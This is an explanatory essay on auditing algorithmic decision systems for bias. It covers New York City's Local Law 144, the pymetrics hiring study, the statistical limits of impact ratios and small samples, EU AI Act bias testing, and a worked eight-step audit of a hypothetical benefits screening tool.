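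These changes are evidence that organisations respond to disparities, but weaker evidence that people were treated more fairly as a result. After Amazon dropped the screener, applicants faced whatever hiring process replaced it, which could also have been biased. Amsterdam's return to its caseworkers illustrates this risk. The hospital study is better evidence of a remedy, because the manufacturer measured how much a new target reduced the disparity in health.

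Narayanan thinks such cases are few, though he says that when a discriminatory algorithm really is the problem, companies and governments have generally been willing to work on it, at least under public scrutiny or the threat of legal action. A metric gave campaigners something specific to demand, which may be one of its main advantages. He finds it has been much harder to get organisations to provide explanations and appeals than to fix statistical disparities.

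However, his count can't show how often metrics lead to improvements, because it draws on harms that became public. A developer who finds a gap and corrects it before launch has little reason to announce it, so the most successful uses of a diagnostic may leave no public record. Developers would also stay quiet if they found a gap and launched the system anyway.

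## What does passing a bias audit show?

A developer who finds a disparity can keep it private unless a law requires publication. New York City's Local Law 144 requires publication for some hiring tools. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer can say that its audited tool passed, although the law sets no pass mark.

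### What Local Law 144 requires

The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains who has to comply. Before using a covered tool, an employer must make sure that an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. These duties fall on the employer, not on the vendor that built the tool.

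The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to assess people for hiring or promotion, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Screening applicants early counts, but searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply does not. The city interprets "substantially" narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors. Two employers could therefore use the same model, but only one would need an audit if the other said it gave more weight to interviews.

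The main calculation is the impact ratio, which in New York City is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In one example from *The Rules of the City of New York*, a résumé screener selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for a ratio of 0.84. The auditor must also compare men with women, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women and white men. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

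Employers usually judge these figures by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice that sets a threshold of 80%. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) describes the city's calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines that contain the rule. But Local Law 144 doesn't adopt that threshold, and DCWP's guide confirms that the law requires no particular action, whatever the result. In another of the city's examples, an employer scores people for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 allows the employer to keep using the tool once it publishes that figure and notifies applicants, though other discrimination laws may not.

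The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that picked people at random would do well in the audit. The audit also covers only the tool's own selections, so it would miss any disparity that managers add when choosing among the people it recommends.

Local Law 144 requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023 federal regulators settled their first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically screened out older applicants. An audit limited to the required comparisons would not have tested for age bias.

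### Which audits the public gets to see

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for published audits and notices at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer uses a covered tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or has an audit and is withholding it. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

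Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Most tools may select groups at similar rates, or employers with bad results may not publish them. Suppose 70 of 100 audited tools have good ratios and 30 have bad ones. If employers publish half of the good results and a tenth of the bad ones, the public sees 35 good audits and three bad ones, so 92% of the published audits look good. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

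The law initially relied on applicants to complain, although many had no way of knowing that a tool had screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's own summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. The department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144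 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Pooled ratios and individual jobs

Better enforcement would get more audits published, but an audit's ratio can still hide disparities. The best evidence comes from pymetrics, the hiring company that had advertised its system as free of bias. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave it no control over the research. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and their 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

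Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers made the final decisions, but Bommasani and colleagues think employers probably rejected most of the applicants the model didn't recommend, because each position received an average of 2,404 applications.

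With all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest gives an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, and pymetrics had reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. About 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants, and about 47 of 883 (5.3%) had it against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as each position's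 most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Disparities can cancel out when an auditor adds jobs together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers for two jobs:

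| | Selected from Group A | Selected from Group B | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First job | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Second job | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

For the first job, the tool selects people from Group B at half the rate of people from Group A. Someone from Group B who applied only for that job does not benefit from Group B's higher selection rate for the second.

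Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any job. Suppose the tool selects half of all applicants for one job and a tenth for another, regardless of group. If 80 people from Group A and 20 from Group B apply for the first job, and the numbers are reversed for the second, the tool selects 42 people from Group A and 18 from Group B. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although the ratio for each job is 1.0. That might prompt someone to ask why most Group B applicants chose the more competitive job, but it doesn't show that the tool treats the groups differently.

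An auditor should choose the level of comparison to match the question, and will often need more than one. In Kentucky, the racial gap in bail appeared only in statewide figures, while federal hiring guidelines call for checking adverse impact job by job. DCWP's guidance lets an employer rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, even if the employers used the tool to fill different types of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend separate ratios for each position, and warn that this may contradict the city's guidance.

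Their study is limited to one vendor, whose games may work differently from résumé screening, and about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. The records also don't show whether the people recommended were better at the job. Showing adverse impact is only the first step in proving discrimination, and it is uncertain how vigorously federal agencies will pursue such cases. President Trump's 2025 Executive Order 14281 brought scrutiny to disparate-impact liability, the legal responsibility for practices that put a group at a disadvantage even without intent. In May 2026 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the order's effect on employment policy remained unclear.

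They also found that 4% of the people who applied for ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, which is more than would happen if the tool's decisions were independent. No impact ratio would reveal this pattern, even one calculated for each job, because tools can each select every racial group at the same rate and still reject the same applicant repeatedly. Pymetrics reused people's game results for up to 330 days, and some employers shared a model. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to large US companies, rejections followed the pattern expected of independent decisions.

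### What a small sample can show

Auditing each job separately leaves fewer people in each comparison. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from Group A and 8 of 50 from Group B. The selection rates are 20% and 16%, so the impact ratio is 0.80 and the tool just meets the four-fifths rule. Selecting one more person from Group B would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and selecting one fewer would have lowered it to 0.70.

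A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. Statisticians usually calculate it from the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√(1/8 − 1/50 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) = 0.33

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.65, and e to the power 0.65 is about 1.91. Dividing and multiplying 0.80 by 1.91 gives an interval of about 0.42 to 1.53. So the tool might select Group B at less than half Group A's rate, or at one and a half times that rate. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.65 and 0.98. In the smaller audit, even a ratio of exactly 1.0 would have an interval of 0.57 to 1.76, so equal rates wouldn't show that the true ratio was above 0.8.

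Such an audit can also miss an unfair tool. Suppose the tool's true selection rate is 14% for Group B and 20% for Group A, a ratio of 0.70. If the audit covers 50 people from Group B, and 20% of Group A is selected, there is a 40% chance that the measured ratio will be 0.80 or more. A tool that truly selects both groups at 20% would reach 0.80 about 81% of the time, so passing is only about twice as likely for the equal tool as for the unequal one.

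Bommasani and colleagues also require statistical significance. An auditor who did the same, even without their correction for testing many positions, would report adverse impact only if the tool selected four or fewer of the 50. That auditor would wrongly flag the equal tool about 2% of the time but catch the unequal one only 15% of the time. Tang, Xie and Zhu argue in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) that these two kinds of mistake call for different tests. A regulator about to declare a violation needs strong protection against false accusations, whereas someone screening for early signs of trouble should accept more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. If an audit designed for the regulator's purpose finds no violation, that is only weak evidence that the tool treats groups equally.

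Local Law 144 leaves most of this to the auditor. DCWP doesn't require statistical significance. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, whatever its size. The "culture fit" example covers 168 people, so its groups of four are just large enough that the auditor has to include them. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people for a useful comparison.

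*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a method in which an auditor checks a system's decisions one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. When the true gap between groups was close to the permitted limit, the audit often ran out of data before reaching a conclusion. Audits for equal opportunity needed more data than audits of selection rates, because they use data only on people who merit the good outcome.

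### An audit that misses most unfair cities

Nobody knows whether a real system is fair, so it is hard to measure how often audits of real systems are right. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, avoided this problem by simulating cities of 800 residents and making decisions fair in some and unfair in others. Their audit uses its own measure instead of the impact ratio. It pairs people with similar qualifications who live in different areas, and looks for pairs in which the person with the bad outcome lives in the area with more of the protected group.

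Even a fair system produces some of these pairs by chance, and the number depends on the city. Bad outcomes may cluster in certain neighbourhoods for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets, and more of the protected group may happen to live there. Jafta and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator declare in advance how much geographic variation is legitimate, and that the auditor then work out what a fair system would look like in that city.

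When outcomes clustered in this way, the audit wrongly flagged 3.4% of fair cities. It detected only 22.4% of unfair ones, partly because it relied on estimates of where the protected group lived. An audit with exact data on where the group lived and on residents' true qualifications would have detected 43.8%.

Based on these figures, failing an audit is stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose a city is equally likely to be fair or unfair before the audit. Fair cities pass 96.6% of the time and unfair ones 77.6%, so a pass raises the chance that the city is fair only from 50% to 55%. A failure raises the chance that it is unfair from 50% to 87%.

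The audit also did worse when it used a threshold from elsewhere. A threshold based on fair cities without clustering wrongly flagged 9.2% of fair cities with clustering, and 21.0% when the audit knew the true locations and qualifications. In one illustration, a borrowed threshold of 0.0441 would fail a fair city that scores 0.0468 and pass an unfair one that scores 0.0405. The audit gets both right when it compares each city's score with what a fair system would produce there. The detection rates apply only to these simulations and don't measure how many biased hiring tools pass audits in New York. But they show that an auditor can keep false alarms close to the intended rate and still miss most unfair systems.

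### How long the evidence lasts

Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, which assumes the tool will behave much the same throughout. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this assumption for large language models, which many organisations rent from a provider that can change or withdraw them.

Facchini asked models to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied to suggest a different gender, origin or level of prestige. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Providers had retired two of the others and withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used.

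GPT-4.1 received identical prompts both times, but its overall pattern of bias differed by more than chance would easily explain. Its preference for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and an apparent preference for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared. Neither change was statistically significant on its own under the study's strictest test, so the evidence is for a change in the overall pattern. When Facchini tested the model again five weeks later, the results were close to those from September 2026.

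A replacement model could be more biased on one measure and less biased on another. The Chinese company DeepSeek's 2025 model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund elite founders than others, and its 2026 successor was 33 points more likely. But among founders who got money, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who had read the first audit and checked only the new model's amounts would have thought the bias had mostly gone.

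The general direction of the bias was more stable, since every model favoured elite founders in every round. An old audit may therefore still identify a bias worth looking for, even when its figures no longer apply. The study concerns investment rather than hiring, and could compare only one model under the same name after a year. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever a model changes, instead of on a fixed schedule, and recording which version produced each response. An employer can follow this advice only if the provider discloses changes to the model, and the notice periods Facchini found ranged from none to six months.

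A system can behave differently in use than it did in an audit. Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before clients used it, but Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact among real applicants.

### Bias testing under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require bias checks for a much wider range of systems, including those used in employment, credit, education and welfare. Article 10 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take steps to prevent and reduce them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules,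 such as medical devices.

The draft technical standard prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026, will help determine what the bias duties mean in practice. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, a provider must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and decide how large an error it will tolerate before it runs any tests. This would make it harder to try several definitions and report whichever one the system satisfies. The draft also states that a system can't do as well as possible on every metric at once.

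Under the draft, the provider has to show that its system is acceptable. This matters most when the sample is small. If a provider had set its limit at an impact ratio of 0.8, the audit with 50 people from Group B couldn't show that the tool met it, because the true ratio might be as low as 0.42. The tool would have passed if it were presumed acceptable until proven otherwise.

But the EU draft lets the provider choose both the metric and the limit it must set, and in most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside auditor. Applicants have no right to see the "bias profile" that reports the results to the authorities, and the provider doesn't have to publish the limit. New York requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no limit on them. The EU draft requires tests of a system's data and output, but only recommends testing its real-world effects on people.

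Napolitano worries most that people can't challenge choices they can't see. She cites an investigation in which the campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw the advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw the one for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that Facebook delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French ruling, arguing that its system shows advertisements to the people most likely to be interested.

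## How should an auditor report a metric result within a wider evaluation?

Meta and the French equality body disagreed about what fair advertising requires, and no ratio could have settled that disagreement. But when reporting a result, an auditor can make clear which question it answers and which remain open.

Suppose the benefits office wants to replace its old screening tool, and the vendor of a new one asks for a certificate that "the system is fair". Staff take a random sample of 5,750 past applications and check each one by hand, whatever anyone decided about it at the time. The auditor then runs the new tool on the sample:

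| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No error, flagged | 244 of 4,000 (6.1%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |
| Error, flagged | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Flags that are right | 300 of 544 (55%) | 150 of 214 (70%) |

The false positive rates are almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.4 percentage points lower for Group B to 2.0 points higher. The office announced before the test that it would accept a gap of up to 2.5 points, so the tool passes.

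### An order of work

That calculation is one part of the fourth of eight steps:

| Step | What the auditor has to choose | Sign that it has gone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Purpose | Which alternatives to consider, including having no tool | Nobody can name the person who approved the goal |
| 2. Target and validity | What independent evidence to check the recorded outcomes against | The only evidence of accuracy comes from the records that trained the tool |
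| 3. Metrics | Which harm to compare, between which groups, and how big a gap to accept | The office chose the metric after seeing the results |
| 4. Measurement | Which offices, benefits and subgroups to report separately | Each group gets a single figure with no interval |
| 5. Comparison | Which existing or possible process to use as a baseline | Nobody has tested the caseworkers |
| 6. Consequences | How long to follow people after a flag | The office records flags but not what happened next |
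| 7. Appeal | Which wrong decisions to trace through the appeal process | Few people appeal, and the office takes this as proof of accuracy |
| 8. Scope and expiry | Which changes call for a new audit | The vendor can update the tool without telling anyone |

The first steps usually take the least work, and failing one can make the rest unnecessary. If the office has no legal power to screen applicants this way, it doesn't need to know the tool's error rates.

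### Frameworks that cover parts of the work

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies audit their own systems before launch. They divided the audit into scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Before testing, auditors review the system's purpose, interview the people who built it and list the ways it could fail. The audit can lead the company to abandon the product. Raji and colleagues thought outside auditors often arrived after the harm and without access to the training data. But a company also has reasons to be lenient when it audits itself. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", and that external audits are better but need credible standards.

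The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out a similar order of work in *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. An organisation first works out a system's purpose, setting and likely effects, then decides whether to go ahead, and measures the risks only if it does. It should also document the risks it can't measure, consider alternatives that don't use AI, and make someone responsible for switching the system off if it doesn't work as intended. In another part of the framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST warns that systems "in which harmful biases are mitigated are not necessarily fair". For example, a system's predictions may be balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities can't use it.

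NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is under revision. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. An auditor who relies on the framework should therefore say which version she used.

Public bodies also have their own impact assessments, three of which Ragnedda and Ruiu describe. Users of UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment consider whether adopting AI is justified. Under the EU's AI Act, some organisations that use high-risk systems must identify the groups affected, assess the risks and arrange redress, but the Act only encourages them to involve those groups "where appropriate". British public bodies publish each system's owner, rationale, data and risks under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

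Ragnedda and Ruiu find these pieces useful but fragmented. Some are voluntary, some cover only certain organisations, and others don't establish who may challenge a system's purpose. They propose adding a "power test" to the existing assessments, made up of four questions:

1. Who defined the problem?
2. Who controls the system?
3. Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors?
4. Who can contest the decision?

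The test is meant to prevent what has been called bias laundering. An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, developers turn it into a technical target, and the system passes a compliance metric. The audit then gives the choice authority with the public, though nobody has examined the choice itself. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

### Before measuring

An auditor applying the power test to the benefits tool first asks who decided to look for errors by investigating applicants, and whether that person considered a simpler form. Narayanan gives organ transplants as an example of what can happen when nobody asks. Algorithmic allocation has favoured utilitarian aims, such as saving as many lives as possible, over considerations such as what recipients deserve. This large shift in medical ethics appears to have happened with little public awareness or debate.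 He also warns that institutions sometimes let the technologists building a model choose its objective, though they have no authority to make such choices for the public.

The auditor should also read the contract at this stage. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public contracts to guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing, and to let an office drop a system without losing essential data. If the vendor can refuse all of this, the auditor may not be able to complete the later steps.

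Next, she has to check the staff's verdicts on the sample, because the false positive rates depend on them. Suppose 30 of the 250 Group B forms that staff marked as containing an error were in fact correct, and the tool flagged 24 of them because it had learned from the same staff. The audit counted those 24 as correct flags. With the verdicts corrected, the tool flagged 88 of the 1,030 people in Group B whose forms were correct, or 8.5%. If staff made no such mistakes in Group A, the gap between the groups is 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.3. The auditor could ask officials from another office to recheck some of the forms without seeing the first verdict or the tool's flag.

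An audit that looks only at the model can easily miss mistakes like these. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, divide bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and say that current remedies focus on computational factors. They add that trustworthy AI also depends on whether a system "does what is claimed".

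The auditor should choose a metric only after that. A wrongly flagged applicant may lose weeks of payments, while someone whose error goes unnoticed may later have to pay money back. Applicants and their advocates know better than a vendor which is worse. As Raji and colleagues put it, the choice between reducing false positives and reducing false negatives is "a question about values". If wrongful investigation is the main harm, the false positive rate is a sensible choice. The auditor should still record that she considered the share of flags that are correct, and that the groups differ by 15 points on this measure. Otherwise readers may assume that the groups were equal on every measure.

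Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, worry that companies will audit only the metrics they do well on. A dated plan makes this harder, and Jafta and colleagues compare it to registering a clinical trial in advance. They also want auditors to report what the verdict would have been under slightly different choices. In their simulated cities, changing how much geographic variation the audit treated as legitimate cut the share of unfair cities it detected from 46.6% to 14.6%, even with exact data. For the benefits tool, a limit of 1.5 points instead of 2.5 would have changed the result, because the interval reaches 2.0.

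### Measuring and comparing

Pooled figures can hide a problem in one office or one type of benefit, so the auditor reports results for each office and benefit type separately, with intervals. Before collecting data, she should work out how many people she needs in each subgroup. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives guidance on this. Suppose the benefits sample includes 100 parents in Group B with correct forms, and the tool flagged 11 of them. The 95% interval for their false positive rate runs from about 6% to 19%, so their true rate could be no higher than that of the rest of Group B, or three times as high.

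The fifth step is to compare the tool with the process it would replace, as Amsterdam did by testing its caseworkers. The auditor can use the caseworkers' original decisions on the same sample. Suppose they caught as many real errors as the tool, but treated the people with correct forms differently:

| People with correct forms | Caseworkers | New tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly flagged in Group A | 160 of 4,000 (4%) | 244 of 4,000 (6.1%) |
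| Wrongly flagged in Group B | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |
| Wrongly flagged in total | 250 | 308 |

The tool nearly closes a five-point gap between the groups. It wrongly flags 26 fewer people in Group B but 84 more in Group A, which adds 58 wrongful investigations overall. Someone who saw only the tool's two rates wouldn't know about this increase.

If a simpler form would prevent half the errors, the office should compare the tool with that form as well as with the caseworkers.

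### After the flag

The sample of past applications can't show how the new tool's flags will affect applicants, so the auditor needs data from a pilot. Suppose a wrongly flagged applicant waits two weeks for payments to resume in Group A, and five weeks in Group B because investigators need translators. For every 1,000 applicants with correct forms, the tool wrongly flags 61 in Group A and 64 in Group B. Group A therefore loses 61 × 2 = 122 weeks of payments and Group B loses 64 × 5 = 320, which is 2.6 times as many even though the false positive rates are almost equal.

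An office may save money by automating its checks while applicants deal with the resulting delays, paperwork and appeals. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to count effects like this as part of the system's performance.

The auditor should test the appeals process separately. In the pilot, the auditor could recheck a random set of flagged applications, find 40 that the tool wrongly flagged, and track what happens to them. If six of those applicants appeal and five win, the office can report that 83% of these appeals succeeded, but the process has corrected only five of the 40 mistakes, or 12.5%. The 34 people who didn't appeal may not have understood the letter, had time to respond, or believed that anyone would listen. Ragnedda and Ruiu would have the auditor check whether people can get the relevant information, challenge their data, reach a responsible official, and receive a timely remedy.

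The official also needs enough time and authority to change the decision. Narayanan describes a pattern in which vendors promise full automation and then, when errors come to light, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. NIST recommends building appeals into the evaluation. For example, the benefits office might record which rule led to each flag that an applicant successfully challenged, and review any rule that keeps appearing.

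### What 6.1% and 6.4% support

The original result supports different claims at different levels:

| Level | What the result supports | Further evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model on this sample | The tool wrongly flagged the two groups at similar rates, if staff judged the forms correctly | A recheck of the staff's verdicts, and larger samples of subgroups such as parents |
| The system in use | The rates will probably be similar for new applicants, if they resemble the sample and the tool stays the same | A test on new applicants, and records of when staff act on a flag or ignore it |
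| The decision process | Wrong flags are about equally common at one step | Waiting times, the share of mistakes that appeals correct, and a comparison with caseworkers |
| The policy | Almost nothing | The errors that screening prevents, the harm it does, the alternatives, and a decision by someone with the authority to make it |

Better evidence at one level doesn't make up for missing evidence at another. A sample ten times as large would make the first row more certain but would still contain no information about waiting times.

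Hartmann and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method, BAFA, which estimates a fairness metric for a language model that the auditor can only query. BAFA trains small stand-in models that match the language model's answers so far, and finds the two with the largest and smallest gaps between groups. It then queries the cases where those two differ most, which quickly narrows the range of possible gaps. In a test on a hate-speech detector, BAFA estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while stratified sampling needed 5,956.

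They accept that such bounds are "a kind of certificate", but only for the chosen metric, the data tested, the assumptions made and the moment of the audit. A system with tight bounds and a good score can still do substantial harm that the metric doesn't capture. For the same reason, they often prefer reporting the uncertainty to giving a pass or fail verdict.

### Writing the finding

For the benefits tool, "the system is fair" could become:

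> In a random sample of 5,750 applications from 2025, among applicants whose forms staff had judged correct, version 2.3 of the tool wrongly flagged 6.1% of Group A and 6.4% of Group B. The difference of 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 2.0) is within the 2.5-point limit the office set before the test. Flags were right more often in Group B (70%) than in Group A (55%). The sample was too small to rule out a much higher rate of wrong flags for parents in Group B. This result does not cover how staff use the flags, how long investigations take, whether appeals correct mistakes, or whether the office should screen applications this way. It expires after one year, or earlier if the vendor changes the model, the office changes the threshold or the form, or different kinds of people start to apply.

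A press officer will want something shorter. The auditor can accurately say, "The tool wrongly flagged the two groups at similar rates in a test on past applications."

The auditor has to word a failure as carefully as a pass. Jafta and colleagues say that failing their audit is evidence of a disparity relative to what the regulator declared fair, but doesn't prove what caused the disparity. They add that when an audit detects few unfair systems, the auditor should describe a pass as weak evidence.

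### Veto, warning or consideration

A metric can act as a veto, so that a system that fails it can't be used, whatever its other merits. This makes sense when the harm is serious, the metric measures that harm fairly directly, and someone with authority set the limit in advance. For example, the benefits office could refuse any tool that wrongly flags more than 10% of any group. Unlike a limit on the gap between groups' error rates, this rule gives the office no reason to level down by wrongly flagging more people in the group with the lower rate.

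A veto also needs a rule for uncertain results. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that an auditor might declare a violation only if the whole interval lies above the legal standard. If the burden of proof is on the office, she should also clear a group only when its whole interval lies below the limit. Groups A and B are both clearly under 10% overall, but the interval for parents in Group B runs from 6% to 19%. These parents are neither cleared nor in violation, so the office should collect more data before using the tool on them.

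When a gap could have an innocent explanation, the metric works better as a warning. Unequal false positive rates, for example, may reflect infra-marginality instead of a double standard. The four-fifths rule is also a warning, but an unreliable one. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call it a crude test that will often flag practices that don't need scrutiny and miss others that do. A warning does little good unless a named person has to investigate by a fixed date and publish an explanation.

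In other cases the metric is one consideration among several. For example, the new tool treats the groups more equally than the caseworkers do, but it subjects 58 more people to wrongful investigation. The auditor can report both figures, but an accountable official has to choose between the tool and the caseworkers.

An auditor can use metrics in all of these ways in the same audit. The auditor could treat the 10% limit as a veto, the 15-point gap in correct flags as a warning, and the comparison with caseworkers as a consideration.

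### Withholding approval after a pass

When a metric serves as a veto, a tool that fails it can't go ahead, but passing isn't enough for approval. An auditor should still withhold approval if the recheck shows that staff's verdicts were unreliable, if the vendor won't allow tests on new applicants, if nobody can show that the office has the legal authority to use the tool, or if wrongly flagged people have no effective appeal. In the pilot, 35 of 40 mistakes went uncorrected, and equal false positive rates don't remedy that.

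Withholding approval is different from finding that a system is unfair. Financial auditors make a similar distinction when they give an adverse opinion because the accounts are materially wrong, or a disclaimer of opinion because they can't get enough evidence to judge. An auditor who never saw the appeal records should say that she can't assess the appeals process.

The auditor's choice is harder if the evidence is complete but she objects to the policy. If legislators have lawfully decided to screen every applicant, she has no special authority to overrule them. She can report how many people the policy harms, how many errors it prevents and what else the office could do. If she thinks the institution itself is unjust, as Green thinks preventive detention is, she can turn down the work. But it would be dishonest to fail the tool on a metric she chose to make it fail, even if she is right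 about the policy.

### Do regulators need a clear line?

A regulator might reply that all of this is too expensive, vague and political. An impact ratio is cheap to calculate and easy to enforce, and a company can tell in advance whether it will comply. Critics of narrow audits see some of the same difficulties. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, says calls for broader "socio-technical" evaluations go in the right direction but have not moved from theory to practice. It finds them prone to "vague and underspecified benchmarks". It also says that both kinds of audit put most of the burden on the people with the fewest resources, and can distract from structural reform.

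The objection that the power test is vague is partly right, because its four questions have no pass mark. But a regulator can set clear requirements for a procedure as well as for a number. It can check whether an office published its purpose, dated its audit plan before the test, rechecked a sample of its records and answered appeals within 30 days. Jafta and colleagues would likewise standardise the procedure instead of the threshold. An office could still follow every step and produce a useless audit, so someone has to read the answers. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions because they encourage box-ticking.

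An audit can cost less when the stakes are lower. Raji and colleagues compare two hypothetical products, a tool that screens families for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. The screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger, while the photo booth might annoy customers or fail to recognise some people's smiles, so the auditor can use a lighter version of the process for the booth. Stopping an audit when a tool fails early also saves money. Suppose the first two steps cost €10,000 per tool and the other six cost €90,000. If three of ten tools fail in the first two steps and go no further, auditing all ten costs €730,000 instead of €1 million.

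None of this settles who pays for a wider audit. If the audit relies on benefit recipients to attend meetings and document their own mistreatment, the AI Now Institute's complaint applies to it. The office could pay them for their time and count that as part of the tool's cost. Narayanan has seen few attempts to measure the cost of human oversight and appeals, and he warns that the costs of regulation are often easier to measure than its benefits. An office could therefore exaggerate the cost of a wide audit, and no one could show what the audit had saved.

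A narrow audit is political too, because someone has to choose the metric and the limit. A wider audit makes more of these choices visible, which may slow the decision. NIST says that measuring trade-offs doesn't settle how to resolve them, and that people should resolve them in a transparent and justifiable way.

A regulator with ten inspectors and a thousand tools can't examine every tool in depth. It could screen them with a simple metric and start by inspecting those that fail. It should also inspect a random sample of those that pass, because otherwise it won't learn how many bad tools the metric misses.
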